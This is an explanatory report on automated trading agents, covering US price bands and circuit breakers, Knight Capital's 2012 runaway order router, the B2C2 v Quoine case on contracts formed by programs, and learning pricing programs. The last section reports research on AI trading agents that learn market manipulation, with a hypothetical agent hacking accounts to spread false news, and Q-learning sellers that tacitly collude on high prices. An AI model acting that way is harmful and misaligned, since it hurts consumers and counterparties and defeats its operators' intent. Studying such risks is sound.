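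Sarao had to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and profits, and the court banned him from trading. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he had already spent four months in a London jail, and the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention because he had helped the government identify other market cheats.

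### From single-stock breakers to price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. The US had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the fall on 6 May triggered none of them. The first new control applied to individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US markets paused trading in it for five minutes. The SEC approved this rule for S&P 500 shares on 10 June 2010 and extended it in September to the shares of about 1,000 large companies and to some exchange-traded funds.

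A breaker of this kind acts only after a bad trade has happened, whereas Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019, prevents the trade. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a computer averages the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes and sets a band around that average, outside which nobody may trade. The band's width depends on the previous day's closing price and on the type of security. The plan puts the shares in two large-company indices and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products in Tier 1, and nearly everything else in Tier 2.

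| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for Tier 1 and for Tier 2 securities under $3.

If a large company's shares have averaged $25.00, for example, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best ask falls to $23.75, a 15-second limit state begins. Trading then pauses for five minutes unless, within those 15 seconds, someone buys the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their orders. A stub quote at one cent is far outside the band, so a market order can't trade with it.

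The bands move with the average price, so they stop jumps but not steady declines. A share that loses 1% a minute for half an hour falls by about a quarter, yet may never touch its lower band. Market-wide breakers can interrupt some of these declines. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) gives the current thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two halt all share trading for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m., and the third ends trading for the day. At its lowest on 6 May 2010, the market was roughly 9% below the previous close, which would probably trigger the first halt today.

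### How the controls have performed

Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 10,763 times in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. Only about one limit state in nine led to a pause, and most ended within 15 seconds without one. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more. The committee that runs the plan saw no need to change the bands. But it consists of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, and its counts measure how often the control acts, not whether it got investors better prices. The rise in pauses could mean that the control prevented more bad trades or interrupted more harmless ones.

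South Korea's exchange has halted all trading unusually often in 2026, a year of large swings in the country's chip-maker shares. It also has a control aimed at trading agents, the "sidecar", which suspends sell orders from programs for five minutes when share futures fall too far. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026) reports that the sidecar took effect at 10:23 a.m. on 7 July. The market kept falling, and at 1:51 p.m. a drop of more than 8% halted all trading for 20 minutes.

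Trading halted again on 29 July, when investors doubted that technology companies' heavy spending on artificial intelligence would pay off, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On 6 November the exchange had to stop trading just after the market opened. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that the main index fell as much as 8.7% and closed down 6%, and that this was the year's tenth or eleventh halt, depending on the count.

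A pause helps most when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly absent, as in the E-mini in 2010. If investors have decided that companies are worth less, they will still want to sell 20 minutes later. The Korean halts seem to have followed mainly this second kind of fall, so the repeated falls don't prove that the breakers failed. The breakers may have prevented some panic selling, but we can't tell from the closing prices.

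The US bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but futures and some shares also trade at other times. On 23 November 2026, about ten minutes before the stock market opened, futures on the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, rose 7% after the chip maker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) explains that the futures then hit a price limit, above which they could not trade. The broader Nasdaq Composite still ended the day up 7.68%. The LULD Plan committee is working on price bands for individual shares during overnight trading, when fewer traders are active and a single large order can move prices further.

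## One faulty trading program: Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012, a single faulty trading agent cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Flash Crash two years earlier had instead involved thousands of agents reacting to one another. The facts here come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

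### Old code behind a reused flag

The agent was an order router called SMARS. It split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to whichever exchanges could fill them.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new scheme for private investors' orders. Knight wrote new SMARS code so its customers could take part. Orders for the scheme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that selects which function a program runs. Knight reused a flag that had once started a function called Power Peg.

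Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where the flag could still start it. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the SMARS code. It didn't retest Power Peg afterwards, so it didn't notice that the program could no longer stop. The fault did no harm as long as no order called Power Peg.

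Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg. From 27 July 2012 it installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

### Why the orders didn't stop

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares, and the router buys 100 at a time:

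| Child order | Shares bought so far | Power Peg with its count | Power Peg without its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | Sends another order | Sends another order |
| 2nd | 200 | Sends another order | Sends another order |
| 3rd | 300 | Stops | Sends another order |
| 4th | 400 | Never gets this far | Sends another order |

Without the count, the function had no stopping condition and could keep sending orders indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

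In about 45 minutes, Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from customers. They resulted in 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, for more than 397 million shares in total. That is nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 a second. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would probably have found nothing wrong.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and had to buy them back. Its own trading also moved prices against it. In 37 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Its loss was about 7% of the two positions combined.

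### Warnings and a failed repair

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Separate orders for pre-market trading had triggered them. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

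When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's monitoring program, PMON, depended entirely on people watching it. It gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, didn't display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

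The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too, and more customer orders set off runaway trading.

Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response to a software failure, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have been safer, because it would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

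### What the market access rule required

Circuit breakers react to market prices and can't detect that one firm is repeatedly filling the same order. Catching that error requires a pre-trade limit, a check outside the trading agent that can reject an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires US brokers to have such limits. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash.

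The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. They must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also reject apparent errors, such as duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size, and check orders over a short period as well as individually. Brokers must have direct and exclusive control of these financial checks and review them at least once a year. Their chief executives must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

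Most of Knight's checks against erroneous orders were in the systems that handled orders before they reached SMARS. The fault arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders that came out. For example, it didn't compare them with the orders that had gone in. Knight did cap the price of SMARS orders, but the cap didn't apply to orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. A pre-trade limit is much less useful if a later program can still multiply the orders.

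Knight had also reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In that review, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had generated quotes from leftover test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other programs could send erroneous orders.

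### How a capital limit would have worked

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position, which adds purchases and short sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. But nothing happened automatically when the account exceeded the limit, because Knight hadn't linked the account to any control that could block orders.

A working limit adds up the account's positions, the orders waiting to trade and the new order. Suppose the account holds positions worth $1,990,000, orders worth $8,000 are waiting, and the router tries to buy 100 shares at $30. The total would be 1,990,000 + 8,000 + 3,000 = $2,001,000, so the check would reject the order. If the check ignored the waiting orders, as Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups did, the total would be $1,993,000 and the order would go through.

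Knight's final gross position was about $6.65 billion. If it grew at a steady pace, it grew by about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second. The table estimates the effect of different limits, assuming that the loss would always have been the same 7% of the position:

| Limit on gross position | Time until it blocks orders | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Less than 1 second | $0.14 million |
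| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| No working limit | – | $460 million |

The real pace was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty. If so, each limit would have taken longer to block orders, but it would have blocked them at the same position and with a similar loss. Smaller positions move prices less, so the loss estimates for the lower limits may be too high.

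A $2 million limit might have blocked legitimate orders, because the account also held positions from ordinary business. But even the $500 million limit would have prevented more than nine tenths of the loss, so a rough limit is enough to avoid a disaster of this size. The limit does have to allow orders that reduce a position, so that the firm can sell what it bought by mistake.

### Who answered for the loss

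The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It censured Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million and to have an independent consultant review its software development and controls. Knight also violated short-selling rules, because SMARS had sold shares that the firm had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow.

In this order, the SEC penalised only the firm, not the technician, the managers or the chief executive. The chief executive had signed an annual certificate in March 2012 stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, but counted it as a violation by the firm.

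There is a good case for not punishing the technician. Anyone who copies software to eight servers often enough will eventually miss one, and the SEC noted that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure. The case for sparing senior management is weaker, since the certificate is meant to make someone at the top responsible for regular checks.

Knight, and therefore its shareholders, bore the trading loss, which was 38 times the penalty. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival, Getco. Knight's orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury, so those who had lost money received nothing from it.

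### What firms must do now

The EU has more detailed requirements for trading agents in a regulation known as RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets. The European Commission (2016) adopted it in July 2016, and its official title is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The table compares its main duties with those in the US rule:

| Control | US market access rule | EU's RTS 6 |
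|---|---|---|
| Testing | No specific tests, but the SEC treated Knight's lack of procedures for installing code as a violation | Tests away from live trading and for compatibility with each exchange; yearly stress tests at twice the highest volumes of the past six months |
| Pre-trade limits | Capital thresholds, and checks on price, size and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order size, number of messages and the firm's risk; automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions |
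| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Responsible staff | Chief executive certifies the controls | A person chosen by senior management approves each new trading agent and substantial update |
| Annual review | Documented review of the controls | Self-assessment and validation report, with senior management's approval |

A kill switch stops an agent's activity and cancels its open orders. The EU's "kill functionality" only cancels open orders, which would have helped Knight little while SMARS kept sending new ones. A separate article of RTS 6 therefore requires arrangements for shutting down the agent itself. Neither measure can reverse completed trades.

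The effectiveness of a kill switch also depends on how quickly people use it. RTS 6 requires alerts about unexpected trading within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, the unwanted position would have reached about $12 million in that time. If staff had then taken five minutes to decide whether to stop trading, it would have grown by about another $740 million. Automatic limits therefore have to contain the damage while people work out what is wrong.

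Testing alone might not have prevented the failure, because the new code worked on all seven servers that received it. Knight needed to check that the code was installed on every server. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review material changes before they go live, and the firm to record who made and who approved each change. This review makes such a mistake less likely, but only if the reviewer checks the servers as well as the plan.

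### What supervisors have found

The UK has kept RTS 6 since leaving the EU. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA, the country's financial regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them at an internal server that every order had to pass through before leaving the firm. At Knight, such a check would have come after SMARS. The firms also generally introduced new agents slowly, starting with small pilot trades.

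The weaknesses were mainly in how firms managed these controls. Some had outdated policies or unclear procedures for testing and installing trading programs, and in some cases nobody had documented who was responsible for the limits. Some self-assessments left out parts of the regulation. These weaknesses resemble Knight's, although ten firms are too few to represent the whole industry. Two firms gave the regulator attestations, which are formal assurances that they will meet the requirements, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

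Market access remains a priority for FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, examined pre-trade controls in 2024 after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore explains what regulators should expect. Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override or avoid by splitting an order. The briefing also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader but allow an override.

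Under the briefing, firms should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch loops like the one in Knight's trading program. In the 300-share example, this check would reject the fourth child order, before any unwanted purchase. A capital limit would act later, but it is still worth having because it works even when a firm loses track of which customer order each trade belongs to, as Knight did.

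ESMA holds firms fully responsible for trading programs they buy from others. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change in a program's output. This is a particular concern for agents that learn from data. According to the briefing, a firm should consider testing an agent again after certain changes, including retraining.

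## Contracts made by two programs: B2C2 v Quoine

Late on 19 April 2017, a trading agent sold a cryptocurrency to two buyers in Singapore at about 250 times the market rate. Another program had placed the buyers' orders, and nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were complete. The exchange, Quoine, reversed them the next day, and the seller, B2C2, sued it. The law can undo some contracts made by mistake, under rules that depend on what each side knew. The Singapore International Commercial Court, in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), had to apply those rules to contracts that nobody knew about when they were made.

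### How the price reached 10 bitcoin

Customers of Quoine's exchange could trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, with an estimated 98% of the market-making trades. Its agent, the Quoter Program, read prices on four outside exchanges and based its orders on them. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read the outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine didn't notice, because the error message for this fault was switched off.

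The order book thinned out over the next six days. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine with the assets in their accounts as security. Quoine's platform constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy the ether back at the prices in the book. With few sellers left, the estimate rose until the platform treated their security as insufficient and automatically placed market orders to buy ether for them.

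Pulsar's purchases started at 11:31 p.m. Greenwich time with the cheapest offers and worked upwards:

| Seller | Price of one ether in bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Quoine's old orders and some of Pulsar's own | 0.039 to 0.042 |
| Mostly other traders | 0.05 to 1 |
| B2C2, from 11:52 p.m. | 9.99999 and 10 |

B2C2 sold about 309 ether to the two customers for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the usual rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the platform took more than 3,000 and left the balance negative. Quoine's chief technology officer admitted in court that the platform should have checked whether customers could pay. With that check, the platform would have stopped buying ether for Pulsar once its 13.5 bitcoin ran out.

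### B2C2's fallback price

B2C2 was a market maker that traded on 15 exchanges. One of its founders, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its software. The program calculated its quotes from the 20 best price levels on each side of the order book, leaving out very small orders. If the book were empty, the program would have had no prices to use and would have stopped working, so Boonen had it always add fallback prices, which he called deep prices, to its internal copy of the book. For ether, the fallback was 10 bitcoin when selling and 0.00001 bitcoin when buying.

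The selling price had at first been close to infinity, and later about 50 bitcoin. Boonen reduced it to 10 in June 2016, partly so that exchanges wouldn't reject the order. He wanted a price at which B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted. The program limited the size of its sell orders, but it valued them at an internal benchmark of $50 per ether rather than at the asking price. At that benchmark and its benchmark of $1,200 per bitcoin, B2C2 exchanged about $15,000 worth of ether for $3.7 million worth of bitcoin that night.

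Quoine argued that Boonen had set the price to profit from other traders' errors. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, found instead that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in a volatile market. Boonen also wanted B2C2 to profit if such a trade ever happened, which Thorley called opportunistic but "in no respect sinister".

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an e-mail with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, but B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin through nine other exchanges.

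### Why Quoine needed the law of mistake

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", but Quoine relied on a sentence in a risk statement on its website, under which it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the sentence wasn't part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. The Court of Appeal added that the sentence wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the system got wrong, whereas B2C2's program was meant to quote 10 bitcoin when the order book was empty.

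After the Flash Crash, US exchanges applied a fixed threshold for cancelling trades. A similar threshold in Quoine's terms would have settled this case without an inquiry into what people knew. Quoine had no such rule, so it argued that the contracts between B2C2 and the two customers were invalid.

Contract law normally holds people to what they appear to have agreed, whatever they privately thought. Unilateral mistake is an exception for cases where one side is mistaken and the other knows it. If a shop accidentally lists a $1,000 printer for $10, and a buyer who realises this orders 100, the shop doesn't have to deliver.

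Singapore has two versions of this rule, one in the common law and one in equity, a more flexible body of law that judges developed to prevent unjust results.

| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side knew | It actually knew of the mistake, or shut its eyes to the obvious | A reasonable person in its position would have known |
| How the other side behaved | No further requirement | Unconscionably |
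| Effect | There was never a contract | A court can set the contract aside |

At least at common law, the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. The classic example is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case in which a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer, thinking they were old when they were new. If the trainer was mistaken only about the age of the oats, he had to accept them, even if the farmer knew of his mistake. He could refuse them only if he believed that the contract promised old oats and the farmer knew he believed this.

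### Whose knowledge counts, and when

Attribution is the legal step that treats an agent's act or knowledge as that of a person or company. Attributing the act of making the contract was straightforward. The Court of Appeal relied on a 2007 English decision that insurers had to honour policies that software had issued automatically, even policies the insurers didn't yet know about. In the same way, B2C2 and the two customers had a contract as soon as one program accepted the other's offer.

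Attributing knowledge was harder. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so nobody there could have known that they involved a mistake. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out after the trial that if only knowledge at the time of the trade counted, a firm could escape the law of mistake entirely by automating its trading.

Quoine asked the courts to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night and to consider what they would have known and agreed. Both courts rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without human involvement. Thorley looked instead at what the programmer had in mind when writing the relevant code.

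Four of the five appeal judges broadly agreed, but they extended the period until the contract was made and included the knowledge of anyone running the program. Otherwise, a firm could discover that other traders were making a mistake, leave its program running and keep the profit.

The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and whether he was trying to exploit this. He didn't need to foresee the exact mistake. He had known that the book might become empty, but he thought a trade at 10 bitcoin unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. He didn't learn of Quoine's fault until after the trades. The e-mail showed only what he thought the next morning, so it couldn't prove that he knew earlier.

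The majority also doubted that the customers' mistake was about a term of the trades, as it had to be. The platform had ordered ether for them at the best available price, and they got it at that price. They had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but this was not a term of the trades, just as the age of the oats was not a term of the contract in *Smith v Hughes*.

Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract. Thorley had declined to make it return the bitcoin because the price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

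The majority's test is hard for a mistaken party to meet, because there is nearly always some conceivable reason for accepting a strange price. It also discourages programmers from thinking carefully about who might pay 250 times the market rate. A court can find that a programmer should have known that anyone paying that price would be mistaken, but it must also find that he acted unconscionably, which is difficult if he never considered the matter.

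### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the common-law defence failed, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. In his view, any reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have thought there had been a major error, and B2C2's own e-mail confirmed it. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

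Quoine's carelessness didn't change his view, because the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable, and he thought the law should cover that case too. His approach protects third parties. For example, a court could refuse to undo the original trade if B2C2 had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer at a normal price.

The majority replied that the parties had committed themselves to trades they wouldn't see in advance, and could have bargained for a right to review them. Holding them to this also matters in practice, because a market maker often offsets a trade on another exchange almost immediately. If a court later cancels the first trade, the market maker is left with the second.

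Mance's approach gives the fairer result here, because nobody seriously thought that ether was worth 10 bitcoin. But it would be harder to apply if the price had been twice the market rate, especially for such a volatile currency. Traders would have to wait for a judge to decide what a reasonable trader would have thought. An exchange that publishes a cancellation threshold in advance avoids this uncertainty and can still undo extreme trades.

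### A program that learns after release

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It also noted that B2C2's program couldn't develop its own responses to new conditions. The judges could therefore trace the sale at 10 bitcoin back to Boonen's decision to enter that number. Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

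Suppose B2C2 had used a program that adjusts its own fallback price to increase profit. The price starts at 0.05 bitcoin. Over the next year the program sells at 0.08, 0.5 and 3 bitcoin when there are few orders in the book, and then one night it quotes 10. Nobody chose this price, and the programmer knew only the goal and the method of adjustment.

If B2C2's staff had examined the earlier sales and realised that the buyers were customers in forced sales, the majority's approach could take that knowledge into account. If they had never looked, B2C2 would probably keep the money. This would reward firms for supervising their programs less, whereas financial regulators want firms to monitor and retest programs that learn. A court could ask what reasonable monitoring would have revealed, but the rule in equity would still require it to find unconscionable conduct.

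Determinism may also be the wrong test. A program that has learned from data and then stopped changing can be fully deterministic, yet its programmer may have no idea what it would do in an empty market. Conversely, nobody could predict the next bid of a random bidder in Gode and Sunder's laboratory markets, but the programmer knew the exact range it would fall in. The majority's reasoning depends on whether somebody could foresee the kind of trade the program would make. Mance's approach avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what the programmer foresaw.

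### Two statutory answers

Every US state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures and records, has enacted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. This confirms that trades like B2C2's can be valid contracts, but it doesn't settle what happens if one side was mistaken.

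Section 10 helps with some errors. For example, a person who accidentally orders 100 items instead of 10 from an automated shop may be able to cancel if the shop's program gave no opportunity to correct the order. When two programs trade with each other, the Act mostly leaves errors to the ordinary law of mistake, so a US court would face much the same question as the judges in Singapore.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting goes further. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide the following year (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't avoid this attribution merely because the result was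 unexpected.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits when the other side can rely on an unexpected action. It can't do so if two conditions are met:

- The party responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

If this article had applied to B2C2's trades, Pulsar could have argued that it had no reason to expect a purchase at 250 times the usual rate. B2C2 could have replied that Pulsar had agreed to automatic purchases at whatever price was available. A court would probably have sided with Pulsar on this point, because agreeing to the market price doesn't mean expecting a market with no other sellers.

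The second condition is less certain, because article 8 doesn't specify when the other party must have known. A market maker should realise in advance that a buyer at such a price is unlikely to expect the trade, so Pulsar would have a better chance than it had under the majority's rule. But the parties can agree to exclude article 8, and B2C2 would have argued that the word "irreversible" did this.

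| Approach | Whose knowledge matters | Could the customers undo the trades? |
|---|---|---|
| Thorley | The programmer's, when writing the code | No |
| Appeal majority | The programmer's or operator's, up to the contract | No |
| Mance | That of a reasonable trader who learns what happened | Yes |
| UNCITRAL's article 8 | The other party's, including what it should have known | Probably, unless the terms exclude it |

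Article 8 is a better starting point for programs that learn, because nobody has to reconstruct what a programmer thought years earlier. It still needs a clear rule on timing, because if knowledge gained after the trade counted, almost any surprising bargain could be challenged.

A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law on automated contracting to all countries in a 2024 resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it passed without a vote. It is unclear whether any country has enacted it. Over 100 jurisdictions now have versions of UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the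 one on automated contracting.

### Agents as legal persons or Roman slaves

Under all of these approaches, a person or company makes the contract through the program. Some legal scholars have proposed making the program itself a legal person that could own property, make contracts and be sued, as a company can. A buyer would then contract with the program and could claim against its assets.

Roman law offers a less radical model. A slave had no legal personality but could make contracts that bound his master. The master often let him manage a fund called a *peculium*, and creditors could generally claim only up to its value. If the master had authorised the transaction, he was liable for the full amount. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo suggested a digital version of this fund for artificial agents.

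In the Quoine case, a fund of this kind would have limited Pulsar's loss to the 13.5 bitcoin in its account. But a check on the customer's balance would have done the same, without any change in the agent's legal status. Limited liability shifts the remaining loss to the counterparty. A principal could give its agent a small fund, let it take large risks and owe nothing more when it failed. To prevent this, the law would have to require a minimum fund or insurance, and other traders would need a way to check that the money was there.

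Legal personality wouldn't solve the problem of knowledge either. A court would have to decide what B2C2's program itself knew. The program had data showing an almost empty order book, but no information about Quoine's passwords or what the buyers believed. The comparison with slaves is weak on this point, because a slave could understand that a customer had made a mistake and tell his master.

Lawmakers have shown limited interest in giving programs legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it said that AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the question again in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, but did not propose a change. Personality might become more useful if an agent kept running after its principal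 had disappeared, since there would otherwise be nobody to sue. This problem did not arise in B2C2 v Quoine, because both companies were solvent and able to litigate for years.

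## Trading and pricing programs that learn forbidden conduct

The mutual fund's execution agent, Knight's order router and B2C2's quoting program all followed rules that people had written. A learning program finds its own rules by trying actions and repeating the profitable ones, and some profitable actions are illegal. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan of the University of Michigan argued in 2017 that as trading agents become more competent, they will make a wider range of decisions on their own. Such agents may find manipulative strategies that nobody asked for, so the law needs clearer boundaries and regulators need the means to enforce them.

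Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, describes four levels of behaviour for an arbitrage agent. At the first level, the agent only searches for price gaps. At the second, it moves prices to widen a gap. At the third, it might create new gaps, for example by inventing financial products. At the fourth, it subverts the market. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, gives the example of an agent that hacks accounts to report false events.

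The argument is that an agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to prefer finding a gap to causing one, because it earns the same either way. A programmer who doesn't want the agent to cause gaps has to anticipate that method and exclude it. However, an agent can learn only from actions it is able to take. A program that can only choose among 15 prices will never hack a news service, but it can learn to keep prices high.

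### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action the program updates a single cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

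Here s is the situation, a is the action, π is the profit the program has just earned, and s′ is the next situation. The last term is the highest Q-value in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new experience counts. The discount factor δ, below 1, makes later profits count for less.

Suppose two sellers both charge a high price. One seller's program has a Q-value of $100 for cutting its price and $99 for keeping it high, so it cuts. It earns $8 this period, but the rival is now likely to cut too, and the best Q-value in the new situation is $80. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new Q-value of cutting is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 80) = $98.40. That is less than $99, so next time the program will probably keep its price high.

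The program must also try actions that look bad, because otherwise it would never correct a wrong estimate. In the usual version, it picks an action at random with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The formula contains nothing about agreements, rivals or the law.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time, remembering only the two prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had a table of 3,375 cells, one for each of the 15 prices it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The programs had no information about demand and could not exchange messages.

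Each unit cost 1 to make. Competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would have charged about 1.9. To place the results between these two points, Calvano and colleagues used a measure called the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

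If a seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, a profit of $185 is a gain of 85%. Across all the learning rates and amounts of experimentation that they tried, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. They then varied the market itself, for one representative setting of the programs:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
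| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| Two sellers that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last figure is close to competition, because rounding to one of 15 prices can by itself produce a gain of about 12%.

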